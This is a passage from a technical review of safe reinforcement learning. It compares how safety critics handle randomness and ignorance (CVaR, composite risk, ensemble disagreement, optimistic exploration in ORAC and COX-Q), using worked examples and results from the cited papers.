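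Greater safety did not reduce speed in these tests. At α = 0.1, the final policy was even faster than a version that maximised the mean, although performance fell sharply at α = 0.05 and below. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer crashes in the data, the critic uses less of its capacity to fit rare extreme outcomes.

### A separate level for each

A designer who pools the two uncertainties can't be strict about one and lenient about the other. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, keep them apart by applying one risk measure inside each ensemble member and another across the members. With CVaR for both, this composite risk is

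$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_A}(Z_1),\dots,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_A}(Z_M)\big]$$

The inner level $\alpha_A$ controls caution about randomness. The outer level $\alpha_E$ controls caution about disagreement, by averaging only the worst fraction $\alpha_E$ of the members' results. The inner step gives 0 and 10 for the unlearned cost. The outer step then keeps the worse result, 10, at $\alpha_E$ = 0.5, and takes the mean, 5, at $\alpha_E$ = 1.

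With the mean as the outer measure, the composite risk turns into a sum:

$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_A}(Z_m)=\frac1M\sum_m\mathbb{E}[Z_m]+\frac1M\sum_m\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_A}(Z_m)-\mathbb{E}[Z_m]\big)$$

In this additive form, the first term on the right is the expected cost over all the plausible models, and the second is the average amount added for randomness. At $\alpha_A$ = 0.5 it gives 5 + 5 = 10 for the random cost and 5 + 0 = 5 for the unlearned one, so it adds nothing for the disagreement. The additive form is also the right-hand side of RACER's inequality. Eriksson and colleagues prove that composite risk is always at least as cautious as the additive form.

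They also object to rules that add up variances, as in earlier work based on the split by Clements and colleagues. Suppose a cost is 0 or 10 with equal chance, so that its mean is 5 and its variance 25. Adding the two gives a score of 30, while a certain cost of 10 scores only 10. The rule therefore ranks the certain cost as safer, even though it is never lower and is higher half the time. CVaR can't produce this error because it is a coherent risk measure. Such measures must satisfy several consistency conditions, including that an action which never costs more can't count as riskier. Eriksson and colleagues prove that nesting one coherent measure in another preserves these conditions.

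The method was tested on a simulated car driving on a five-lane highway among ten other vehicles. The ensemble had four members, each trained on a random third of the data. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Agent | Crashes | Mean return | CVaR of return at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distributional critic, no caution | 840 | 25.96 | 19.50 |
| Ensemble, no caution | 617 | 26.56 | 20.88 |
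| Ensemble, additive risk | 646 | 26.82 | 21.54 |
| Ensemble, composite risk | 341 | 27.43 | 24.16 |

Caution about randomness alone made no clear difference to crashes, since the gap between 617 and 646 is much smaller than the standard errors of 100 and 128. Adding caution about disagreement cut crashes by 47%. The return rose too, because the simulator's reward already penalises unsafe driving. Eriksson and colleagues didn't test caution about disagreement alone, so we can't tell whether the inner CVaR contributed anything.

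The method also weights the ensemble members unequally. The stated aim is to give outliers less weight, but the published formula and worked example give them more. Three critics whose distributions lie 0.48, 0.92 and 0.74 from the pooled distribution receive weights of 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34. The direction of the weighting matters a great deal for safety because, in RACER's rollover, the outlier was the only critic that had identified the failure, and giving it less weight would have weakened the warning.

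Composite risk takes more computing time, mostly because of the ensemble. A highway run took about 3.4 times as long as one with a single distributional critic. In a simple pole-balancing task, increasing the ensemble from one member to eight reduced falls from about 5,300 to 3,500 but took 35 times as long.

### Caution about disagreement alone

Many safety critics predict only a mean, so they can be cautious about errors in that mean but not about bad luck. A common rule is to use the highest mean that any ensemble member predicts. The table compares this rule with the others, using a level of 0.5 for every CVaR.

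| Predictions of the two critics | Pooled CVaR | Additive risk | Composite risk | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5 and 0, 0, 15, 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 and 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6.25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the highest mean equals the ordinary mean, so a limit of 8 would allow an action that has a cost of 10 half the time. The last two rows show that neither pooled nor composite risk is always more cautious, so a designer can't carry a limit over from one to the other.

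Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the highest mean after training has finished. Their agent can't update its network's weights during deployment. It adapts only by taking the history of its recent episodes as an input. A shield subtracts the highest of four critics' cost predictions from the budget B that remains in the episode. If the result is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight by

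$$\exp\big(-(\max_m Q_m(s,a)-B)\big)$$

Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the critics predict costs of 3, 4, 4 and 7 for one action. The highest prediction exceeds the budget by 2, so the weight falls to 0.135, even though the average prediction of 4.5 is within budget. If the agent would otherwise have been equally likely to choose this action or one that all four critics predict will stay within budget, the probability of the risky action falls from 50% to 12%.

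Kwon and colleagues prove that an action's safety margin carries over to the next step, minus the amount by which the critic underestimates the cost and a term for errors in predicting the next state. These errors add up over an episode. The agent can also lose margin by picking an action other than the one with the lowest cost, since the shield makes actions that exceed the cost budget less likely but doesn't forbid them.

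Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded policy with the same policy without a shield on five tasks. In Ant, a simulated walking task, the mean cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and the return rose from 248 to 324. In HalfCheetah, another locomotion task, the cost fell by 81% but the return fell by 39%. They suspect that the critics were too pessimistic there, because the errors in predicting the next state were largest in that task. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded one for the first two or three episodes, and lower costs after that. The comparison also doesn't show how much the maximum adds over a budget check that uses the average prediction.

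Another drawback of the maximum is that it depends on the size of the ensemble. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of four predictions lies about one standard deviation above their average, and the highest of ten about one and a half. Adding critics to improve the estimate therefore also makes the agent more cautious.

Pessimism about missing data doesn't require an ensemble. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a single critic to overestimate the probability of failure, by minimising

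$$\omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_c(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the usual squared error against the bootstrapped target y. The first term lowers predictions for actions in the recorded data and raises them for actions the current policy π would take, with a strength set by ω. If the policy repeats what the agent has already done, the two effects roughly cancel. If all the recorded actions near the metal ramp turn away from it and the current policy would drive on, the first term raises the prediction for driving on.

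The agent then filters sampled actions by a threshold, much as in Srinivasan and colleagues' method, but this threshold adapts to experience. It equals (1 − γ) times the difference between the allowed failure rate and the rate in the previous round of training. If the agent failed more often than allowed in that round, the threshold is negative, no action passes, and the agent takes the one with the lowest prediction.

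In simulated tasks such as navigation, pushing a block and walking on four legs, this reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. One of those methods, which used an ensemble of safety critics, also reached nearly zero failures, but later in training. Even with an allowed failure rate of zero, the agent failed quite a few times early on, when the critic was inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal has to fail a few times.

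Leaving out the shape of the distribution does little harm here, because a single probability fully describes a binary outcome. The lack of any measure of the critic's epistemic uncertainty matters more. The size of the overestimate depends on ω and on the mix of actions, so a prediction of 0.2 might reflect a well-measured risk or a deliberate overestimate.

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, separate the two more cleanly. Five critics predict the mean cost, a Lagrange multiplier controls the average prediction, and a separate penalty depends only on the critics' standard deviation σ. The penalty comes from a formula that Louis Bachelier devised in 1900 for pricing options, which gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a reference level. Hou and colleagues place the level $c_0$ standard deviations above the critics' mean, so the mean cancels out:

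$$R=\sigma\,\big[\varphi(c_0)-c_0\,\Phi(-c_0)\big]$$

At the default settings, $c_0$ is about 1.8 and the bracket is about 0.0145. Despite its origin, the penalty is just a constant times the disagreement, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments covered seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, 175 runs in all. The cost was artificial, combining a small term for large actions with a rare spike when the observation values grew too large. No other method had both a higher mean return and a lower tail cost in any task. However, the multiplier also scales the disagreement penalty, so the penalty has no effect while the multiplier is zero. The multiplier was positive in only 14.2% of all logged updates and 0.1% of those in the Ant task, so the good results in Ant can't come from caution about disagreement.

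Hou and colleagues also tested what the disagreement measures. They retrained the critics without the fifth of the data with the largest observation values, then checked whether disagreement identified that region in new episodes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.753, compared with 0.585 when they removed a random fifth instead. But across 15 trained policies, disagreement had almost no correlation with the size of the critics' errors (−0.03). One likely reason is that all five critics learn from the same bootstrapped targets and so make the same mistakes. The penalty also does not address hazards that are random but well measured, such as the drone's gap.

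### The case for opposite signs

All these rules make an unfamiliar action less attractive. The earlier comparison of actions K and U is an argument against doing so. K causes harm at random one time in ten, while U has a 10% chance of being harmful every time. A single trial would reveal whether U is harmful, so the agent did best to avoid K and try U. A penalty on disagreement discourages the trial that would remove the disagreement, so the penalty can last indefinitely. A penalty on randomness doesn't have this problem, because more trials wouldn't make K safer.

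On this view, the decision rule should give the two uncertainties opposite signs, as Clements and colleagues' cliff-edge agent does. There is little direct evidence from safety critics. Hou and colleagues compared their penalty for disagreement with ignoring it and with giving a bonus for it, in runs of 500,000 steps. The tail cost is the highest cost per step among 20 test episodes, and the figures are averages over five seeds.

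| Use of disagreement | Button: return | Tail cost | Push: return | Tail cost | Hopper: return | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 16.3 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 851 | 0.007 |
| None | 15.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 534 | 0.009 |
| Bonus | 14.3 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 354 | 0.007 |

The bonus gave the lowest return in all three tasks and the highest tail cost in two. But the penalty wasn't clearly better than ignoring disagreement, and most of these differences are uncertain because the results varied so much between seeds.

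The experiment is also a harsh test of the bonus. Hou and colleagues tested the same policy they had trained with the bonus, so it still favored unfamiliar actions when exploration was no longer useful. An agent could instead collect data with one policy and deploy another trained without the bonus. The comparison also changes more than the sign of the term, because the multiplier no longer applied once the term moved to the reward side. As a result, the bonus acted in every update, while the penalty acted only in some.

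The signs can also differ between reward and cost. An agent might seek out actions whose reward is uncertain, provided that its cost critics all predict that they are safe. Keswani and colleagues similarly conclude that reward critics should drive exploration while the cost critic stays stable. But this doesn't help with U, because the agent already knows its reward and can learn its cost only from a trial or from information from elsewhere.

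### Hardware, simulation and deployment

When a robot trains on costly hardware, caution about both kinds of uncertainty fits best, as long as the agent has a low-risk way to learn, such as RACER's gradual limits. If random failures are minor but unknown ones could destroy the robot, composite risk is better because the designer can set a stricter level for disagreement. If an ensemble would take too much computation, a single pessimistic critic is an alternative, but the designer then can't tell which actions deserve a careful test.

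In simulation, a crash wastes only computing time, so the agent can seek out unfamiliar actions on which the critics disagree and learn which ones are harmful. It should still learn to avoid randomness, because the final policy will face it outside the simulator. A tail constraint should apply to that final policy, with the bonus for disagreement limited to the policy that collects the data. Critics that agree after a million simulated trips up the metal ramp may still have learned the simulator's friction instead of the real ramp's.

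During deployment with fixed weights, the agent can't benefit from a trial unless it has a memory, as in Kwon and colleagues' method, or someone reviews its record. Without either, the argument for seeking out ignorance no longer applies, and repeated use makes ignorance worse than randomness. Over ten uses without stopping, K and U both cause one harm on average, but in the worst tenth of cases K averages about 2.8 harms and U averages ten. A pooled CVaR for a single use misses this difference because it gives K and U the same score. A fixed policy that will repeat the same choice many times, or run on many robots, therefore needs extra caution about disagreement.

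The critic also needs to be cautious about randomness, and using the highest mean doesn't achieve this. An action might cost 40 in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise, which gives it a mean cost of 4. If all four critics predicted that mean correctly and the remaining budget were 5, Kwon and colleagues' shield would apply no penalty. Having each critic predict the full cost distribution and using the highest of their CVaRs would account for the rare large cost. This would be a composite risk, with the outer level set so strictly that only the most pessimistic critic counts.

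## When does caution stop an agent from finding the safe course?

A safety critic tends to correct its estimates of harm when they are too low but not when they are too high. If the critic underestimates the harm an action will cause, the agent takes the action and the critic trains on the actual harm. If it overestimates the harm, a cautious agent avoids the action, so the critic gets no new data and the estimate stays wrong.

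Suppose an action always has a safety cost of 4 and the limit is 5. Half of a group of agents initially estimate the cost at 2 and half at 6, so their errors average zero. The agents with the low estimate try the action and soon learn that its cost is 4, while the others refuse it and so never correct their estimate. The group's average estimate is now 5, and half of the agents have permanently ruled out a safe action.

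*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trap for rewards and calls it pessimistic underexploration. Methods such as soft actor-critic train two reward critics and use the lower prediction, so that the policy doesn't chase rewards that one critic has overestimated. If the lower prediction has a false peak, the policy settles there and tries a narrower range of actions, though only actions further away would reveal the mistake. A reward prediction that is too high attracts the agent, and the resulting data corrects it. For costs, low predictions attract the agent, so predictions that are too high can go uncorrected.

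*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that overestimating costs helps in regions where costs really are high, because it keeps the agent away. But a high estimate looks the same whether the true cost is high or low.

### Agents that stay near the start

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports the loop in a small grid world, where an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal and stepping into the water ends the episode with a penalty. The agent's early falls lowered its predicted values everywhere, even on cells far from the water. It then explored less and less, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out.

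Another agent received each cell's distance to the nearest water as an additional input. It learned low values for the cells beside the water and high values for those further inland, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. Moves on the island have no random effects, so the first agent's low values for the inland cells were an error that more data could have corrected, but those values stopped the agent from collecting that data.

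A strict limit makes this more likely. In another task, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. As Mani and colleagues lowered the cost limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less, and at a limit of 0.01 it stopped moving. Resetting the network, a known remedy for agents that rely too much on early experience, caused significantly more failures on the island and barely improved performance.

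They propose learning the missing safety information from experience. A second network predicts how many steps away the next failure is likely to be, and the policy receives this prediction as an extra input. On a driving task, this raised the average success rate of a standard constrained method from 9% to 47% and reduced total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997, although success rates varied widely between runs.

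### The guarded maze

The maze in which WCSAC sometimes took neither route to the goal shows how the loop can keep an agent from finding a safe alternative. McCarthy and colleagues adapted the maze from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). The agent starts in the lower left of a grid and observes only its own position. The short path passes a spot where a guard may be standing, and costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is there. The long path always costs 4. The constraint limits the CVaR of the cost at level 0.05 to 5.

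| Route | Mean cost, guard chance 0.15 | Mean cost, guard chance 0.1 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit on the mean allows the short path, and an agent trained with such a limit took it in every run. A limit on the tail rules out the short path and leaves the long path as the best choice. The short path's tail of 20 is aleatoric because the agent can't see the guard. (Greenberg and colleagues instead call the guard epistemic and the agent's own random actions aleatoric.) The long path's cost isn't random, so any predicted tail above 4 is a learning error. WCSAC's critic includes that error in its risk estimate, and the policy avoids it as it would the risk from the guard.

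The Lagrange multiplier λ may not get the agent unstuck. In the maze, the agent loses 1 point of reward for each of its first 32 steps and earns 16 at the goal. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns −32. Suppose the short path takes 12 steps and the long one 24, so that they earn 4 and −8. The table subtracts λ times the predicted CVaR from each reward.

| λ | Short path | Long path, CVaR correctly predicted as 4 | Long path, CVaR wrongly predicted as 15 | Neither |
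|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −26 | −14 | −30.5 | −32 |
| 1.7 | −30 | −14.8 | −33.5 | −32 |
| 2 | −36 | −16 | −38 | −32 |

With a correct critic, the long path is the best option in every row. With the wrong prediction, the agent takes neither path at λ = 2. Its estimated cost is below the limit, so λ falls, and at λ = 1.7 the short path becomes the best option. The agent goes back to it, the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and λ rises again. The long path isn't the best option at any λ, and the same is true for any predicted CVaR above about 13.

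Random exploration is a slow way out because the long path takes many steps in the right direction, and a random step is as likely to move the agent back as forward.

McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC ten times at each guard probability, for 500,000 steps per run. It found the long path in 60% of runs when the guard's chance of appearing was 0.15, but in only 30% when it was 0.1. They don't explain why a rarer guard makes the task harder. The critic may take longer to learn the short path's tail, which would leave less time to find the long path.

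### Optimism where the critics disagree

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) uses one policy to collect data and trains another for deployment. The deployed policy, called the target policy, learns as in WCSAC. The exploration policy starts from the target policy's action and shifts it towards actions that might be better than the critics predict.

ORAC trains an ensemble of quantile cost critics. For each quantile k, it takes the average of the critics' predictions, μ, and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, σ:

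$$\hat q_k(s,a)=\mu_k(s,a)-\beta_C\,\sigma_k(s,a)$$

ORAC then computes the CVaR from the lowered quantiles. In the maze, it uses two critics and $\beta_C$ = 2. Suppose the tail consists of two quantiles, and for the long path one critic predicts 4 and 4 while the other predicts 8 and 12. Across the two critics, the quantiles average 6 and 8, which gives a CVaR of 7, above the limit of 5. The standard deviations are 2 and 4, so the lowered quantiles are 2 and 0 and the optimistic CVaR is 1. On the short path, which the agent has tried often, both critics might predict 20 and 20, so the standard deviations are zero and the CVaR stays at 20. The exploration policy thus stays cautious about the guard but treats the long path as within the limit.

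For reward, ORAC adds a multiple of the disagreement between two reward critics to their average. It combines the two optimistic estimates with a new weight on cost:

$$\bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-(d-\hat Q_C)\big)$$

where $\hat Q_C$ is the optimistic CVaR. At λ = 2 and d = 5, the weight is 0 for the long path, so only reward guides exploration there. For the short path it is 17.

The last step changes the action. Let g be the direction in which the combined estimate, $\hat Q_R-\bar\lambda\hat Q_C$, improves fastest around the target policy's average action $\mu_T$. The exploration policy's average action is

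$$\mu_E=\mu_T+\delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\,g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma_T\,g}}$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the variance of the target policy's actions. For an action with a single dimension, this is a shift of δ standard deviations, however steep the predicted improvement. In the experiments, δ starts at 4 and falls steadily to 0 by the end of training.

The shift comes from Ciosek and colleagues, who say that limiting it keeps training stable and makes the agent less likely to take a catastrophically bad action. The limit also keeps the action within the range where the direction g is still reliable.

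When the agent explores the long path, the real cost of 4 enters the replay buffer and the critics can correct their predictions. The target policy can then choose the path without using an optimistic estimate. But if both critics had predicted 20 for the long path, their disagreement would be zero and ORAC would not lower the estimate.

### Did optimism fix the overestimate?

ORAC found the long path in 100% of runs at a guard probability of 0.15 and in 80% at 0.1.

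| | Guard chance 0.15: found long path | Average steps needed | Guard chance 0.1: found long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 | 30% | 425,000 |
| ORAC | 100% | 230,000 | 80% | 263,000 |

With ten runs each, either difference in success rates could be luck, since two equally good methods would differ this much in about 7% to 9% of such experiments. But the combined difference, 18 successes in 20 runs against 9 in 20, is unlikely to be luck.

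The evidence that ORAC learns faster is weaker, because most of its apparent speed advantage comes from failing less often. The averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs took about 180,000 steps at the higher guard probability, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At the lower probability they took 250,000, compared with about 204,000 for ORAC.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to overestimated costs on the long path, but they infer this from the agents' behavior. The paper's supplement doesn't include the critics' cost predictions for that path, which would test this explanation directly.

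Reward could also explain the result. In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze, so McCarthy and colleagues put a bonus of +1 there to encourage exploration of the long path. Both methods' success rates therefore depend partly on this bonus. ORAC is also optimistic about reward, and this alone might have drawn it along the path. Running it in the maze with $\beta_C$ = 0 would separate the two explanations.

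Optimisation problems may also stop an agent from finding the safe course. When McCarthy and colleagues replaced WCSAC's CVaR calculation with Kim and colleagues' version, the agent never found the solution, and they suspect that the new version is harder to optimise.

Greenberg and colleagues show that an agent can miss the long path even without a cost critic. In their version of the maze, the guard takes a payment out of the reward, and the agent maximises the CVaR of its return by learning only from the worst 5% of episodes in each batch. The update weights each of these episodes by how far its return R lies below the cut-off q for the worst 5%:

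$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau_i)$$

Here N is the number of episodes in the batch, and the last factor is the direction that makes episode τ more likely. During training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and had the same low return. Every episode in the worst 5% then has R = q, so the update is zero. The successful episodes fall outside that 5% and don't affect the update, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. They prove that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, an agent with batches of 400 has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping within a million updates.

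Their remedy starts with α = 1, so the agent learns from all episodes, and gradually lowers α to the intended level. It also samples difficult conditions more often. In a similar maze, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) again found that the standard method failed because the low returns were identical.

WCSAC avoids this blindness to success because it applies the CVaR only to cost and learns about reward from all episodes. But an agent can get stuck in the same maze for different reasons, so one that takes neither path hasn't necessarily overestimated the cost of the safe path.

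### Navigation tasks and a building

McCarthy and colleagues also compared the methods in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, using five cost critics and ten training runs per agent. Both methods used Kim and colleagues' version of the CVaR here. The table gives each agent's CVaR at the level α used in its training.

| Task | WCSAC: reward | ORAC: reward | WCSAC: CVaR | ORAC: CVaR |
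|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, α = 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal, α = 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton, α = 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton, α = 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

The ranges overlap in every comparison. WCSAC's average CVaR exceeded the limit in three of the four settings, and ORAC's in only one, PointButton at α = 0.25, where it exceeded the limit by more than WCSAC's did. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's reward in that setting significantly higher, but the difference is 1.1, and the ranges extend about three times that far on either side of the averages.

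McCarthy and colleagues' own variations suggest that much of this is noise. ORAC's CVaR in PointButton at α = 0.5 was 9.9, 14.6, 9.6 and 14.1 with 2, 3, 5 and 8 cost critics. The number of critics had no consistent effect, and the CVaR varied by more than the difference between ORAC and WCSAC in the main comparison. More optimism about cost didn't lead to more harm, since the CVaR was 14.3 at $\beta_C$ = 0.5, 9.6 at 1 and 10.3 at 1.5. They suggest that enough optimism gives the critics more useful experience, but the figures for 0.5 and 1.5 come from only four runs each.

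The third test was CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent controls a building's heating, cooling and battery for a month. The reward falls as demand on the electricity grid rises, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature is from its target. Power cuts come at random and can last for hours. The agent can't prevent them but can prepare by charging the battery.

At α = 0.05, ORAC earned −1,299 ± 57, compared with −1,418 ± 119 for WCSAC. Their CVaRs averaged 703 ± 26 and 700 ± 39, both within the limit of 720, though both ranges extended beyond it. ORAC kept the building within the comfortable range more of the time during power cuts. A mean-limited agent earned far more, at −606, but had a CVaR of 861. ORAC therefore recovered about 15% of the reward that WCSAC lost through caution. Optimism still shows a clear benefit only in the maze, which McCarthy and colleagues chose to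 show the problem.

### Counting visits instead of comparing critics

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, had earlier combined optimistic exploration with a cautious goal. Their agent has no cost limit and maximises the CVaR of its reward return. It measures ignorance by n, the number of times it has tried an action in a state. If F(x) is the predicted probability that the return is at most x, the agent uses

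$$\tilde F(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;F(x)-\frac{k}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

for every x below the highest possible return, where k sets the amount of optimism. This moves a share k/√n of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best one.

For costs, the same rule moves probability from the highest costs to the lowest possible cost. Suppose the critic predicts a 30% chance of a cost of 20 and a 70% chance of a cost of 4, and k = 0.4. Without optimism, the CVaR at 0.25 is 20. After one trial, the rule moves 40% of the probability, and the CVaR falls to 4. If the prediction stays the same, the CVaR is 10.4 after four trials and 20 again after a hundred. The agent is therefore more willing to try an unfamiliar action, but a risk that persists in the data eventually counts in full.

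This rule could help where ORAC can't, because the small number of visits would make the agent optimistic about the long path even if all the critics predicted the same excessive cost for it. But a robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so Keramati and colleagues estimate n from a second model, which learns how common each kind of state and action is.

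The paper proves that, with a large enough k, the estimated CVaR of the return is very likely to be at least as high as the true one, at every level α at once. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It doesn't cover an agent that keeps changing its policy, as the paper's agent does.

One test shows why random exploration is a poor substitute for optimism. A machine passes through 25 states, and in each one the agent can either replace it, which ends the episode, or keep it running. Replacement is cheapest in the last state, at about 10. Keeping the machine running there costs 8 on average, but the cost varies a lot, so the best policy for the CVaR at 0.25 is to replace it in that state. An agent that chose at random would reach the last state about once in 17 million episodes. The optimistic agent quickly learned the best policy.

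Keramati and colleagues tuned the optimistic method on one simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and tested it on three others. During learning, blood sugar became dangerously high or low in 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% of episodes, compared with 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% for an agent that explored at random. The optimistic agent had fewer bad episodes because it found a good policy sooner, although it wasn't designed to explore safely. They recommend the method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

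ORAC has a similar restriction because it explores optimistically with real actions and, as Li and colleagues note, doesn't enforce the cost limit while it collects data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* instead applies optimism in simulation. The agent learns a model of its environment and trains in it, with a bonus for situations the model predicts poorly. In the real environment, a pessimistic cost estimate still determines when the fallback policy takes over. Each real episode improves the model and lowers the pessimistic estimate, so the agent can go further before handing over control. This breaks the loop without a dangerous trial, but only if the agent starts with a safe fallback policy.

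## When is dangerous exploration wrongly allowed?

A critic that underestimates a hazard corrects its estimate only after harm occurs, which may take hundreds of visits if the harm is rare. Until then, the agent explores a dangerous area that its critics predict is safe.

### A hazard that hasn't happened yet

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it crosses a patch of wet floor. Its chance of crossing 100 times without falling is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it does, its critics train on 100 costs of zero, and the best fit to that data is zero at every quantile. Every critic in an ensemble can learn this, in which case the mean, the CVaR and the disagreement between the critics are all zero.

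The same record doesn't show that the floor is safe. The highest fall rate p that would still give 100 safe crossings at least 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05$$

which gives about 3%. If a fall costs 1,000, the expected cost of a crossing could be as high as 30. The true figure is 10, and the critics predict 0. With a limit of 5, the crossing passes only because of the critics' figure. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of safe crossings, so it takes about 3,000 of them to bring it down to 0.1%.

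The usual ways of making ensemble members differ don't help when the data contains no falls. Resampling gives each critic different examples, but they are all zeros. Randomised priors keep predictions different where data is missing, but here data is plentiful and training cancels the priors out. If the data contains a single fall and each experience enters each critic's buffer with probability 0.5, as in Hoel and colleagues' truck experiments, about half the critics learn a fall rate near 2% and the others still predict zero. Disagreement can therefore reveal a hazard only after it has occurred.

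Visit counts distinguish 100 safe crossings from 3,000, which the critics fail to do. Keramati and colleagues used such counts to make an agent optimistic about rarely tried actions. A safety critic could instead use them to be cautious, by adding the remaining bound to its predicted risk. But the bound assumes that the crossings are independent and alike, and a robot with continuous sensor readings must first identify which past situations resemble the present one.

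### Noise that looks like ignorance

Optimistic methods such as ORAC lower the predicted cost of an action when the critics disagree about it, on the assumption that a few trials will resolve the disagreement. When costs are random, the critics can disagree for much longer. Suppose a passage costs 20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Its mean cost is 6, above a limit of 5, and its standard deviation is about 9.2. If each critic averages the costs of its own n visits, the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 9.2/√n. An estimate two standard deviations below the mean is 2.3 after 25 visits and 4.2 after 100, and it stays under the limit until about visit 336. If the passage always cost 6, the critics would agree after one visit and the estimate would already exceed the limit.

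So far the disagreement is genuine ignorance about the mean, and it does shrink. But neural networks don't average all their data equally. If a critic moves a fixed share η of the way towards each cost it observes, its prediction never settles. The variance of the prediction stays at

$$\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the cost. At η = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at 2.1 and the optimistic estimate hovers around 1.8, no matter how often the agent visits. Smaller updates reduce the fluctuation without removing it. The agent is then treating action K from the earlier example, the random hazard, as if it were the unlearned action U, and it goes back for information that no visit can provide.

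*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) describes the reward version of this problem. While an agent is still learning, the spread of its predicted returns reflects both randomness and ignorance. Only the ignorance fades with learning, so an agent given a bonus for spread eventually favours actions with highly variable returns. The paper's remedy is to shrink the bonus on a schedule, much as ORAC shrinks its exploratory shift. This limits how long the error can last, but it also ends the optimism about actions the agent hasn't tried.

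*OVD-Explorer* (2023) points out that a risk-averse policy avoids noisy areas indiscriminately and explores too little. An area can be both noisy and poorly known, and some visits to such areas are worth making.

### A confident guess

Critics can also agree closely about something they have never seen. Five critics trained only on dry concrete might predict costs of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for the robot's metal ramp, where the true cost is 20. The critics agreed about the wet floor because they had a hundred uninformative visits to it, but they have never visited the ramp and agree about it because they extrapolate in the same way. Any safeguard that relies on disagreement between critics fails in this case.

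### Putting a budget on optimism

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q (Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning) to add the cost limit that ORAC lacks during data collection. Like ORAC, COX-Q shifts the policy's average action towards actions that look better under optimistic estimates, but it restricts the direction and length of the shift.

The exploration direction depends on two gradients, g_r and g_c, which point where the optimistic reward and cost estimates, respectively, rise fastest. While the predicted mean cost is within the limit, the agent follows g_r alone. Above the limit, COX-Q uses the direction closest to g_r − λg_c, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, that neither lowers the estimated reward nor raises the estimated cost. This adjustment is needed because g_r − λg_c can still raise the estimated cost when the reward gradient is large.

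Suppose an action consists of a speed and a steering angle, with equal exploration noise in both. The reward gradient is (3, 2), the cost gradient is (1, 0) and λ = 1. The combined direction is (2, 2), which speeds the robot up and so raises the cost. Removing the part along the cost gradient leaves (0, 2), so the robot steers as before but doesn't accelerate.

The length of the step depends on how much of the budget remains:

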